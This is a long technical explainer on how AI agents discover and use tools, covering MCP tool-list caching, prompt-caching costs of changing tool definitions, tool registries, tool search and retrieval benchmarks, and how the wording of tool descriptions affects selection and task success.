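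The length of the delay also depends on the client's software. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, which documents the Python library, describes a client that uses saved lists by default and keeps each one until it expires, a notice arrives, or the program requests a new one. If the program doesn't request a new list after an error, it keeps getting the old one. The library also caps every lifetime at 24 hours, which limits the harm if a server specifies a month-long lifetime by mistake. The library's default lifetime for servers is zero, so the client fetches the list every time unless the server's owner sets a longer lifetime.

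A longer lifetime reduces traffic but delays updates. A client that uses the list constantly will fetch it up to 1,440 times a day with a one-minute lifetime and 24 times with a one-hour lifetime. An hour's delay hardly matters when the owner is adding a tool. To withdraw `issue_refund` without causing failed calls, the payment company can remove it from the list first and keep the function running for another hour, plus a margin for clients that are slow to refresh. If the company is withdrawing the tool because it is dangerous, the server has to refuse calls at once.

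A smaller risk is that the pages of a long list may be inconsistent. Each page has its own lifetime, and the protocol does not guarantee that pages fetched at different times match. A client that combines an old first page with a new second page may list one tool twice and miss another. Refetching the whole list from the first page fixes this.

### Why adding one definition can be expensive

Once the client has the new list, the shop's program still has to decide when to show it to the model. For conversations already in progress, the timing affects the bill because of prompt caching.

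The model provider charges by the token, a word or part of a word. Because the program sends the whole conversation again at every turn, the model would normally process all of it from scratch. But the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the provider can store the results for the start of a request and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. If one character changes, the provider can reuse at most the results before that point, and the model has to process the rest again.

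Anthropic puts tool definitions first in the prompt, followed by the system message and the conversation. Changing the definitions therefore invalidates the cache for all three, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*.

The cost is easy to work out. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* listed stored tokens at 0.1 times the normal input price, and tokens that the provider processes and stores for five minutes at 1.25 times. Suppose a customer's conversation has reached 60,000 tokens, including the tool definitions. The customer sends a new message of 500 tokens, and the definition of `issue_refund` takes 300. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, the next request costs:

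| What the program does | Calculation, in tokens at the normal price | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adds no tool | 60,000 × 0.1 + 500 × 1.25 = 6,625 | $0.033 |
| Adds the definition to the list at the front | 60,800 × 1.25 = 76,000 | $0.38 |
| Adds the definition at the end of the conversation | 60,000 × 0.1 + 800 × 1.25 = 7,000 | $0.035 |

Putting a 300-token definition at the front makes the request more than eleven times as expensive, and slower too. The program pays this once per conversation, since the next request can reuse the newly stored results. A shop with a dozen open chats won't notice, but a company with a hundred thousand of them would pay about $35,000 for one added tool. (That is an upper estimate, because conversations that begin with the same definitions and instructions can share the stored results for that part.)

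The order of the list matters for the same reason. If a server returned `issue_refund` before `track_parcel` in one reply and after it in the next, the text at the front of the request would change, and the shop would pay the higher price even though no tool had been added. Under the July specification, servers should return tools in the same order as long as the tools haven't changed.

Unreliable servers can cause the same expense. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, a guide to the company's coding agent, identifies a server connecting or disconnecting mid-session as the most common cause when tool definitions are at the front of the prompt. A server that drops out for a minute changes the text twice, once when its tools leave the list and again when they return.

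Developers get around this by putting new definitions at the end, as in the last row of the table. Claude Code does this by default on supported models through tool search, which loads a definition only when the model looks for it. Where tool search isn't available, Claude Code sometimes delays the change. If reloading its plugins would force the model to process the whole conversation again, it shows a warning and leaves the old set in place until the user insists. Meanwhile, the conversation continues without the new tool, even though the client already has it.

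A program can also wait to update the definitions until the stored results expire, which happens after five minutes or an hour, depending on what the developer paid for. If the customer replies the next morning, the provider has to process the whole conversation again anyway, so updating the definitions then costs almost nothing extra.

To withdraw a tool, the program can leave its definition in place and block calls to it. Claude Code does this when a user forbids a tool while tool search is active. The model's context then contains a wrong description, but a clear error message keeps the error from doing damage.

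### Finding servers and agents nobody has configured

So far we have assumed that the shop's client has the payment server's address. Usually a programmer has typed it into a configuration file. That is fine for a few connections, but Caylent, a cloud consultancy, points out that each application with its own list is one more place where the information can become outdated. A registry replaces these separate lists with a single one. Public and private registries differ in what they list and how much they check.

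The official MCP Registry, which the protocol's maintainers opened in September 2025, is a public catalogue of servers. An entry gives the server's name, description and version, and either a package to install or a web address to connect to. It doesn't list the server's tools, so after finding the payment company's server there, the client still has to send a `tools/list` request. The registry's search is basic and matches parts of a server's name. Its maintainers expect other catalogues to copy the entries and add better search and their own reviews.

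For agents, the Agent2Agent protocol's agent card serves a similar purpose. The delivery company normally publishes its returns agent's card at a standard address on its website, so any program with the company's domain name can fetch it. Agent2Agent has no built-in search service, so a program without the domain name needs a registry that collects the cards to find the agent.

The *ARD Specification* (Agentic Resource Discovery, 2026), by Junjie Bu of Google, R.V. Guha, and Shaun Smith of Hugging Face, is meant to make that kind of search work across many registries. It was at version 0.91 and still a proposal in August 2026. A company describes each tool, skill or agent once, on its own domain, and discovery services index these entries, much as search engines index web pages. The entries use JSON-LD, a data format that links each field to a shared vocabulary, so a service can read the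 fields it recognises and keep the rest for others. An orchestrator would describe what it needs to a search service and receive a few candidates. The service can use information that would take up too much of the model's context, such as typical requests, publisher identity and usage patterns.

AWS's Agent Registry, which became generally available on 31 August 2026, is a private catalogue for one organisation that can list servers, agents, skills, tools and anything else the customer wants (AWS, 2026). The registry is an MCP server, so an orchestrator can search it as it would use any other tool. The registry can also detect agents running on AWS's own platform and add them automatically.

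AWS's *Search for registry records*, written for the preview version, describes two searches that run at once. One compares the meaning of the query with the full content of each record, and the other matches words. The registry merges the results into one ranking and returns 10 records by default and 20 at most. A request to "book a flight" can find a record called `travel-reservation-service`. Conditions such as "only MCP servers" belong in a separate filter. InfoQ (2026) reports that when an early user, Tahara, wrote such conditions into the query, the search returned every record in the registry.

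Approval adds another delay before a new tool or agent appears in search results. The search returns only approved records, and a record can take from a few seconds to a few minutes to appear after approval. InfoQ reported that during the preview, any edit returned a record to draft status, and its owner had to submit it for approval again. AWS changed the registry's data model at general availability, so this rule may have changed.

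| | What an entry contains | How software finds it | What the system checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Server name, description, version, package or address | By name, or through other catalogues | The publisher controls the account or domain in the name |
| Agent card | The agent's description, skills, version and addresses | At a standard address on the owner's domain, or in a registry | Control of the domain, and a digital signature if the owner adds one |
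| Agentic Resource Discovery | A description of a tool, skill, agent or server | Through search services that can refer queries to each other | The tie between the entry and its publisher |
| AWS Agent Registry | A server definition, agent card, skill or custom record | By meaning and by words, among approved records | The record's format, and whatever the organisation's reviewers look at |

### What a verified entry proves

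Most of the checks in the last column establish who published an entry. To publish in the MCP Registry under a name that begins `com.examplepay`, the payment company has to prove that it controls examplepay.com by adding a record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. For a name based on a GitHub account, the publisher has to log in to that account. These checks prevent a stranger from publishing a refund tool under the company's name and collecting customers' order numbers. The stranger can still register and prove control of examplepay-refunds.com, so someone at the shop has to know which domain belongs to the payment company.

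Verifying who published a tool does not show that the tool works as described. If the payment service switches from dollars to cents unannounced, as in the earlier example, every automatic check still passes, because the domain belongs to the right company, any signature on the entry is valid, and the schema is well formed. The optional annotations in which an MCP server describes how its tools behave have the same limit. The specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and even a trusted server's owner can forget to update them.

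Human review can go further, but only if the reviewers test the tool. AWS lets each organisation set its own criteria for security, compliance and quality, and AWS's *Concepts and terminology* describes a setting that determines whether records need manual review. An "approved" tool may therefore have been tested by an engineer for a week or not reviewed by anyone. The approval also covers only the record. If the payment company changes the function after approval but leaves the description alone, a registry that automatically copies descriptions from the server will not detect the change.

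Only running a tool gives direct evidence of how it behaves. Before offering `issue_refund` to customers, the shop could refund $1.00 on a test order, check that $1.00 arrives rather than one cent, and repeat the test every night. Any catalogue could store the date and result of such a test beside the tool's description, which would be more useful to an orchestrator than another signature. The returns agent is harder to test. The delivery company's card may list "arranges returns for damaged goods" as a skill, but one successful return is weak evidence of that skill because the agent may handle the next customer's photographs differently.

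## How does the model find the right tool among thousands?

Suppose the shop has now connected servers for payments, deliveries, stock, accounts and marketing, and its orchestrator can reach 400 tools. A customer with a cracked mug needs only one or two of them. Putting all 400 definitions in context would use up tokens and make wrong choices more likely.

### What a large catalogue costs

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from November 2025, gives approximate token counts for five common servers:

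| Server | Tools | Tokens in definitions | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All five | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

Slack has a third as many tools as GitHub but uses almost as much context, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how much context they use. Anthropic had seen tool definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems. Prompt caching makes the repeated tokens cheap, and at the prices used earlier, 55,000 stored tokens add less than three cents to each request. But they still occupy the context. If a model can read 200,000 tokens at once, the definitions from these five servers fill more than a quarter of that before the customer writes anything.

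Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 available, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Tool search tool*. Mistakes are especially common among tools with similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

Anthropic doesn't publish the data behind the 30-to-50 figure, and other tests suggest that similarity between tools matters at least as much as their number. *SPRING-5* (2026) gave an agent one, five or ten deliberately dissimilar tools and found that its costs hardly changed, but suggests that a catalogue of similar tools would be a harder test. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of agents on Earth-science problems, an agent with 170 tools scored 9.8 points lower than one with six general tools and used 19% more tokens. But the score did not fall steadily as the catalogue grew, and the paper's explanation is that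 the extra tools offered similar analyses with different assumptions about units and variables. The software company Fullstory, in *Benchmarking Gemini's tool-calling limits*, found Gemini 3 Flash almost completely reliable with fewer than 100 tools. An orchestrator may therefore handle 80 very different tools better than 20 that all issue some kind of refund.

### One search, step by step

Tool search avoids both problems by loading only the definitions that a search returns. In Anthropic's version, the shop's program still sends all 400 definitions with every request, but it marks most of them `defer_loading: true`. Anthropic's servers keep those definitions out of the model's context. At the start, the only tools in context are a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any tools the shop keeps loaded. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most used tools loaded.

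Say `issue_refund` is not among them, and the customer writes that the mug arrived cracked and asks for the $18.50 back. The model calls the search tool with a pattern:

```json
{
  "name": "tool_search_tool_regex",
  "input": {"pattern": "refund|money.?back"}
}
```

The pattern is a regular expression, a compact notation for matching text. Here `|` means "or" and `.?` allows one optional character, so the pattern matches "refund", "money back" and "money-back". The servers test it against the names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions of all the deferred tools, and return references to those that match:

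```json
{
  "tool_references": [
    {"type": "tool_reference", "tool_name": "issue_refund"},
    {"type": "tool_reference", "tool_name": "get_refund_status"}
  ]
}
```

The servers then expand each reference into the tool's full definition at that point in the conversation. Only now can the model see that `issue_refund` needs an order number and an amount. It writes the call, and the shop's program runs it. The model can use both tools in later turns without searching again, unless the program has since shortened the conversation to save space. In that case, according to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the model has to repeat the search.

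A search returns at most five tools by default, though the model can ask for more. If nothing matches, the search returns an empty list rather than an error, and the model has to try other words or tell the customer it can't help.

The pattern above does not match `issue_store_credit`, because the tool's description ("Adds credit to a customer's account, to spend on a later order") contains neither "refund" nor "money back". The model can't offer store credit unless it searches for that separately.

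Anthropic's other built-in search takes a query in ordinary language and ranks the definitions with BM25, a formula long used in search engines. BM25 scores a text by how many of the query's words it contains, with more weight for rare words and a correction for long texts. Like a regular expression, it depends on shared words. Embedding search compares meanings instead. A program computes an embedding for every definition in advance, then embeds the query and ranks the tools by how close their embeddings are to the query's. It might well connect "I'd rather pick out another mug" with store credit. Anthropic doesn't provide embedding search, but developers can write their own search tool that returns the same kind of references.

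### Adding one entry

To add `issue_store_credit`, the shop's program puts one more deferred definition in the list it sends, and the next search covers it. The prompt cache stays valid. With embedding search, the program also computes one embedding for the new tool. Neither method requires training. This advantage shrinks if a company trains its search model on a particular set of tools. Red Hat's *A Practical Approach to Smart Tool Retrieval for Enterprise AI Agents* (2025) notes that such models struggle when the tools change.

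OpenAI offers a similar feature for GPT-5.4 and later models, but the model gets more information before it searches. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model can read the name and description of each individually deferred function, but not its parameters. If a developer groups functions into a namespace or an MCP server, the model sees only the group's name and description. OpenAI recommends groups, preferably with fewer than ten functions each, because they save more tokens and its models have mostly been trained on searching them.

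Grouping can hide a new tool. If the shop puts `issue_store_credit` in a group described as "Card refunds", the model is unlikely to open that group when a customer asks for store credit. The shop would also have to rewrite the group's description. Because that description comes at the start of the request, the change would probably invalidate the cache for open conversations.

OpenAI also lets the shop's own program run the search and return tools that were not in the original request, so a tool published mid-conversation can still be added. Some frameworks supply search for models that don't have it built in. Pydantic's *Tool Search* describes one that uses Anthropic's or OpenAI's built-in search where it can and a local search function elsewhere.

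### Precision and recall

Researchers usually judge a search by two fractions:

```
recall    = needed tools that the search loaded / all needed tools
precision = needed tools that the search loaded / all tools loaded
```

If a customer wants a refund but has lost the order number, the model needs two tools, `find_order` and `issue_refund`. A search that loads ten tools, including both of these, has 100% recall and 20% precision. Loading only `issue_refund` raises precision to 100% but lowers recall to 50%, and the refund fails because the model has no way to get the order number.

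A search with a recall of 50% finds only half the tools a task needs, which can leave the agent unable to complete it. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must find an issue in a project tracker before editing it. In the toolkits of Arcade, a company that supplies tools to agents, 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can provide. Some researchers therefore also report completeness, the share of tasks for which the search loaded every needed tool.

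An agent that searches several times can easily reach high recall and low precision. If a task needs three tools and the model runs three searches that return five tools each, it may load all three needed tools and twelve others, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. In *Δτ-Bench*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured similar figures in a changing catalogue, where OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had a recall of 90.4% and a precision of 19.9%. This trade-off is often sensible because an unneeded tool definition uses several hundred tokens, while a missing one can make the whole task fail.

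Measured precision is also usually lower than true precision. *Indexing the Unreadable* (2026) points out that nobody can label every equivalent tool in a large collection, so a search that returns an unlabeled equivalent gets no credit for it.

### How often search finds the tool

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, merged more than 30 datasets into a test with 7,615 tasks and 43,215 tools. They gave the wording of each task to existing search models and checked the first ten results. No model found more than 52% of the needed tools, and none found the complete set for more than 35% of tasks on average. The best embedding model scored 33.8 out of 100 on nDCG, which gives more credit when the right tools are near the top of the results. ColBERT, which does well at ordinary document search, found complete sets less often than BM25.

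One cause is that people don't phrase requests the way developers phrase documentation. A customer who wants money back, for example, does not write "refunds all or part of a card payment". On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording between tasks and the right tools was 0.06, compared with 0.11 to 0.34 in four ordinary search benchmarks. Adding a sentence that described the kind of tool wanted raised the best embedding model's score from 33.8 to 42.7. But GPT-4o had access to the right tools when it wrote those sentences, so a deployed model without that information would gain less.

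The misses also lowered task pass rates. In one group of tasks, GPT-3.5's pass rate was 50.6% with tools picked by a search model, 11.4 points lower than with the benchmark's hand-picked set. Shi and colleagues then trained search models on more than 200,000 examples, which improved both search results and pass rates.

An orchestrator can also write its own search queries instead of using the user's request. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Apple, compared the two methods on 46,984 functions from public web services, with five search results per task. To write the queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash made up functions that would suit the request, and the search then looked for real functions that resembled them.

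| Kind of task | Recall with the user's words | Recall with invented functions |
|---|---|---|
| Functions of one tool | 37.2% | 28.9% |
| Several tools in one category | 14.3% | 18.8% |
| Several tools across categories | 16.0% | 17.2% (within chance) |

Inventing functions helped when a request combined several needs, since each invented function could find a different tool. It hurt when the request already contained the tool's name. A request for "programming memes from Reddit" closely matched a tool called Programming Memes Reddit, but the model's invented `reddit_api_client` did not. The extra step also increased token use by 75% to 104%. Recall was low partly because the tasks with several tools in one category needed 6.5 functions on average and the search returned only five. But recall also fell for both methods as the catalogue grew from 1,000 to 47,000 functions.

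Agents do much better when they can search a smaller catalogue repeatedly. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), agents searched 511 tools with simple keyword matching. The three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the expected tools and called 81% to 83% of them, while a weaker model found about 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 found almost the same share, so tool discovery does not explain the difference in their results. The shop with 400 tools is much closer to this case than to Apple's.

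Even with repeated searching, though, retrieval gets worse as the number of tools grows. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. With 4,000 tools, a single retrieval step scored 0.50 and searching over several turns scored 0.57. With 8,000 tools, the scores fell to 0.42 and 0.52, and both were lower still with 16,000. A model trained by reinforcement learning to search did best at every size.

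The best search method also depends on the size of the catalogue. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested 2,800 tools with requests written to resemble real people's, and found that beyond 2,000 tools, searching by meaning clearly beat both keyword search and putting every tool in context. Wording can matter even in a small catalogue. In a set of 199 tools, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) found that the keyword method BM25 ranked the right tool first for only 33% of queries, while an embedding model did so for 60%. The tools had names like `reflect_notes`, which shares no words with a question about time dilation.

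### How long should the shortlist be?

The search only needs to put the right tool on a short list if the orchestrator can then pick it out. Müller calls this approach "filter, reason, act". An embedding model filters the catalogue down to a few candidates, and a language model reads their definitions and chooses one. He tested it with 100 queries and more than 10,000 tools. The search's top result was the right tool for 75% of queries, or 80% when a language model judged correctness. When Gemini 2.0 Flash chose among the top five, accuracy rose to nearly 90%. With only 100 queries, each figure could be off by six to nine points, but a gain of about 15 points on the same queries is unlikely to be due to chance.

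The result depends on two probabilities:

```
chance of choosing the right tool =
    chance that the right tool is on the shortlist
    × chance that the model picks it when it is there
```

A longer list of candidate tools is more likely to include the right one, but the model tends to choose less accurately from it. Repantis and colleagues at Meta measured both effects with 370 functions and 120 test queries. BM25 ranked the functions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick exactly one from the list.

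| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Picked when on the list | Right tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

In the middle row, a small trained program decided how many of the top-ranked tools to show Claude for each query. Its shorter lists gave Claude fewer chances to pick wrongly but left out the right tool more often. The 1.6-point difference between the last two rows is about two queries, so neither method clearly won. Claude's mistakes were concentrated in the harder cases. For the 23 queries where BM25 ranked the right tool second to fifth, the five-tool list always included it, but Claude picked it only 60.9% of the time.

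Repantis and colleagues trained their program with a measure from *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) that compares a search with random selection:

```
bits over random = log2( share of queries with the right tool on the list
                         / share expected from a random list of that length )
```

A random list of five tools out of 370 contains the right one 1.35% of the time, so a success rate of 84.2% scores log2(84.2 / 1.35), or about 6.0 bits. Showing all 370 tools gives perfect recall but scores zero bits, because a random list of 370 would also contain the right tool. Near-perfect recall therefore means little if the list includes most of the catalogue. But this score should not be the only goal, because the one-tool list scored highest, at 7.9 bits, and led to the fewest right choices.

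### Does search improve finished tasks?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both compared performance on whole tasks with and without tool search. In internal evaluations on large collections of MCP tools, which Anthropic reported in a November 2025 post, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. In one setup with more than 50 tools, it reduced the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic did not publish the tasks or say how many there were, and it has since replaced both models, so the results are weak evidence of how much Claude Fable 5.2 would gain.

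OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports that tool search cut total token use by 47% without changing accuracy on 250 tasks from Scale's MCP Atlas benchmark, with all 36 of the benchmark's servers connected. Newer models may be less confused by long lists of tools, which would also fit with Opus 4.5 gaining less accuracy from tool search than Opus 4 did. But this is only a guess, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests and models.

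Each search also takes time because it adds a round trip. Anthropic advises that with fewer than about ten tools, loading them all at the start is typically faster.

### Tools that search misses

The orchestrator rarely plans to use a tool that search misses. Zhang and colleagues found that at least 96% of the functions the model planned to use came from the search results. When the results contained none of the right functions, the model still planned to use wrong ones about 70% of the time. If the shop's search returned `refund_shipping_fee` and left out `issue_refund`, the customer could get the postage refunded but not the price of the mug. Zhang and colleagues did not run the planned calls, so they could not count how many such mistakes an error message would have stopped.

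The model may also never search. In one set of tests in *SkillBrowser* (2026), which lets agents search a library of skills, the model GLM-5.1 found the right skill every time it searched, but it searched in only 34% of runs. Anthropic suggests listing the available categories of tools in the system message, for instance by telling the model it can search for tools to handle refunds, deliveries and stock. The shop would have to update that line when it adds a new kind of tool.

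A new tool faces a further problem if the search index includes records of how agents have used each tool, because it has none yet. Red Hat describes a method called Tool2Vec, which represents a tool by the average embedding of example questions it can answer, instead of by its description. This brings the index closer to the way users write, and the method's developers reported recall gains of up to 30.5%. A developer can write or generate these questions for a new tool on its first day, so the method doesn't need usage records.

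*STUN-Bench* (2026) tested retrieval of unused tools by withholding usage records for 172 tools. An index of descriptions alone ranked the right tool in the top 200 for 96.1% of the queries that needed one of these tools, compared with 96.7% of all queries. An index that included pooled usage records retrieved far fewer of the unused tools. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval of Unused Tools* (2026) reached the same conclusion. This is probably because a tool with five stored examples has six chances to match a query, while a new tool has only its description and so ranks lower.

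In two of the three collections in the second study, the researchers chose the unused tools at random, and they caution that tools that are actually new may differ. A new tool often resembles an existing one, as `issue_store_credit` resembles `issue_refund`, and then it competes in search with a tool that has a long record of use. The shop could keep the new tool from being crowded out by reserving one or two of the five search results for the best matches on description alone.

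## How much depends on how the description is written?

Search, selection and the call itself all depend on text that the tool's owner wrote, so an orchestrator can ignore or misuse a tool whose code works perfectly. Suppose a hurried programmer at the shop had described `issue_refund` like this:

```
Processes refunds.
```

Published tools have descriptions about this short. PayPal's official tool for creating invoices, for example, was described as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link" (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*). The middle column below, read from top to bottom, is a repaired description of the refund tool.

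| Part | Repaired text | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Refunds all or part of a card payment for one order. | The model uses the tool to cancel an order |
| When to use it | Use it when a customer reports a problem with a delivered order and wants the money back. For store credit, use `issue_store_credit`. | The model refunds a customer who would rather pick out another mug |
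| Parameters | `amount` is in US dollars, so 18.50 means $18.50. | The model sends 1850 |
| Result | Returns a refund number and a status, "done" or "pending". | The model announces that the money has arrived while the refund is still pending |
| Side effects | Emails the customer at once. Nobody can reverse the refund. | The model tries a small refund to check an order number |
| Limits | Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval. The service refuses orders older than 90 days. | The model promises a $300 refund |

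Hasan and colleagues based their own list of parts on Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, and it also includes examples and sufficient length. *From Docs to Descriptions* is the source of the entries for results and side effects, and it counts their absence as a fault.

### How common the faults are

*From Docs to Descriptions* collected 10,831 public MCP servers in March 2025 and used a language model to compare the tools' descriptions with their code. The model flagged 7,894 cases of repeated tool names, equal to 73% of the number of servers. It also flagged 3,449 descriptions that gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 that omitted what the tool returns, and 2,972 that omitted when to use it. Repeated names are the least worrying of these problems because the client can add a prefix when names from two servers clash. A wrong parameter meaning, such as the wrong unit for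 `amount`, can do damage even when only one server is connected.

Hasan and colleagues had three language models rate each part of 856 tool descriptions from 103 servers on a scale of 1 to 5, and counted an average below 3 as a fault. They found at least one fault in 97.1% of descriptions. About 90% omitted limits or guidance on when to use the tool, and 56% did not make the tool's purpose clear. Descriptions from companies such as GitHub and PayPal were no better than those from volunteers. The 56% is stronger evidence of a problem than the 97.1%, which partly reflects a strict standard. A description could fail for lack of good examples, and the same study later found that removing examples made no significant difference to results.

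Stored procedures, or skills, have similar problems. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, compiled 26 faults by reversing the advice in 29 online guides to writing skills, and found at least one in over 99% of 238 skill files. Skill authors rarely removed a fault later. The count shows how often skill files depart from advice chosen by majority vote among the guides, but the researchers did not measure whether the faults made agents perform worse.

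### Which description does the model choose?

For the selection experiments in *From Docs to Descriptions*, the researchers wrote several descriptions of the same code, each good or bad in one respect, for ten kinds of server. They then tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 requests ranging from "Read file." to detailed instructions with a path and a reason. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers so that names could not affect the choice.

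| What varied | Chosen when good | Chosen when bad | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality (what the tool does and when to use it) | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

A clear description of the tool's function helped most with the shortest requests, where the difference was 14.2 points. Completeness mattered more when the request was detailed.

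The model was not given the code, so it could not tell a true description from a false one. The accuracy result probably arose because the model responded to features that tend to accompany accuracy, such as specific statements about parameters. A specific but false description might have done equally well.

In another test, the researchers assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The model picked the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. Random choice would pick it 20% of the time, but that is not the model's rate before the rewrite, so the actual gain may be larger or smaller than 52 points. The user gained nothing from the model's preference, because all five servers could do the job.

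### Does a better description get the task done?

Hasan and colleagues also measured task completion. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as finance, code repositories and maps. They first ran the tools to collect real examples and limits, and the rewrites filled in every part of each description. Four models then attempted the tasks.

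| Model | Tasks finished, original | Tasks finished, rewritten | Average steps, original | Average steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 points, and the median number of steps rose by 67%. The original scores of the top three models come from the benchmark's own publication, so other differences between the two sets of runs may have affected the comparison. Hasan and colleagues ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next, which finished 49 tasks with the rewritten descriptions and 36 with the originals, and took fewer steps with the rewrites. Its rewrites were shorter than the other models' and covered only purpose, guidance and limits, because its context was too small for the full text.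 The cleanest comparison in the study therefore supports better descriptions of moderate length, and provides no evidence that they require more steps.

The rewritten descriptions did worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area. These drops are weak evidence against long descriptions, because three of them amount to a single task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 fell from 15 to 10 of the 55 web-search tasks, but the researchers had replaced the search tool as well.

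Runs with some parts of the description left out give better evidence that extra text can hurt. On 40 finance tasks, GPT-4.1 finished 27 when the description included only purpose and guidance, and 23 with the full description. The guidance for a share-price tool included a useful warning to set the end date one day later than expected. The limits that GPT-4.1-mini had written for the same tool included a remark about a contradiction that "requires disambiguation", which the agent could not act on. On the map tasks, the full description did better, by 31% to 20%. Differences of four or five tasks could be due to chance, and no combination of parts was best everywhere.

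### Completeness and length

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) tested the effects of a description's length and content separately. An agent had to report five configuration values that appeared only in the description. When the description contained one, three or five of the values, the agent got that many right. A 38-word description and a 664-word one with the same five facts helped equally. This result is almost guaranteed because the task was a plain lookup, and longer descriptions also take up more context in an orchestrator with hundreds of tools. Still, it suggests that an owner should check which facts are missing from a description before considering its length.

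Some kinds of information in a tool's description help more than others. Lu and colleagues found that adding or removing one kind of information in a tool's documentation changed the task success rate by 6.34 points on average. With GPT-4o, adding the conditions under which a call is allowed raised success in all three kinds of office task they report in detail, by between 0.75 and 11.25 points. The $200 approval limit is one such condition. Only 2 of the 14 tool collections they surveyed (24,955 tools in total) included this kind of information. Adding a flag that marks parameters as required raised success by 2.5 points in data analysis but lowered it by 5.6 in email tasks. The experiment used only 26 tools, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

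Pasting in documentation written for people can also backfire. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without the official documentation for two business systems, ServiceNow and ERPNext. ServiceNow's reference pages list every function without indicating which ones suit common jobs, and agents that read them chose needlessly complicated methods and used many of their allotted calls on reading. Each ERPNext page explains how to create or manage one kind of record, and agents used these pages to find names they could not have discovered from the schema.

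### One tool, three descriptions

Two descriptions of the same tool can produce very different behaviour even when a person would call both adequate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave open models questions about molecules in five wordings, along with programs that compute the answers exactly. Models that called a program were right 97% to 100% of the time, so a model's score depended almost entirely on how often it called one. The researchers also tried different descriptions of the same programs with three of the models. The table shows the share of questions on which each model called a program.

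| Tool description | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the main experiment) | 84% | 50% | 89% |
| B | 97% | 94% | 100% |
| C | 88% | 64% | 98% |

The effect on accuracy follows from simple arithmetic:

```
accuracy = accuracy without a call
           + share of questions with a call
             × (accuracy with a call − accuracy without a call)
```

Phi-4 scored 52% without tools and 98% when the researchers put the program's answer in its prompt. With description A it should score about 0.52 + 0.50 × 0.46 = 75%, which matches its measured score. With description B, the same calculation gives about 95% for the same program, model and questions.

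Moving the description into the system message also changed how often a model made a call, by up to half for some wordings of the question. The question's wording had its own effect, and telling the model to reply with only the answer generally reduced calls the most.

These were mostly small open models writing calls as plain text. When three of them used their built-in format for tool calls, they called a program on every molecule question under every wording. The shop uses its provider's built-in format, so wording is probably less of a risk for it. But even with the built-in format, Mistral-Small-24B made calls on 28% to 90% of questions about financial tables, depending on the wording. The tools for those questions returned only intermediate values.

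### Training a model to rewrite descriptions

Few tool owners will test several wordings on several models, and a catalogue of hundreds of tools makes it impractical by hand. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do the rewriting. They worked in four steps:

1. They took 5,576 working web services from a public collection, used 991 for training, and set aside 4,585 for testing.
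2. They generated 2,189 requests, most of which needed several tools in sequence, and recorded an agent's successes and failures on them.
3. A stronger language model rewrote each training description, first by following general guidelines and then by adding rules drawn from the failures, such as the formats a parameter accepts.
4. They trained the small model to reproduce these improved descriptions. Early in training, most examples included a summary of the agent's runs. Later, most contained only the original description and schema.

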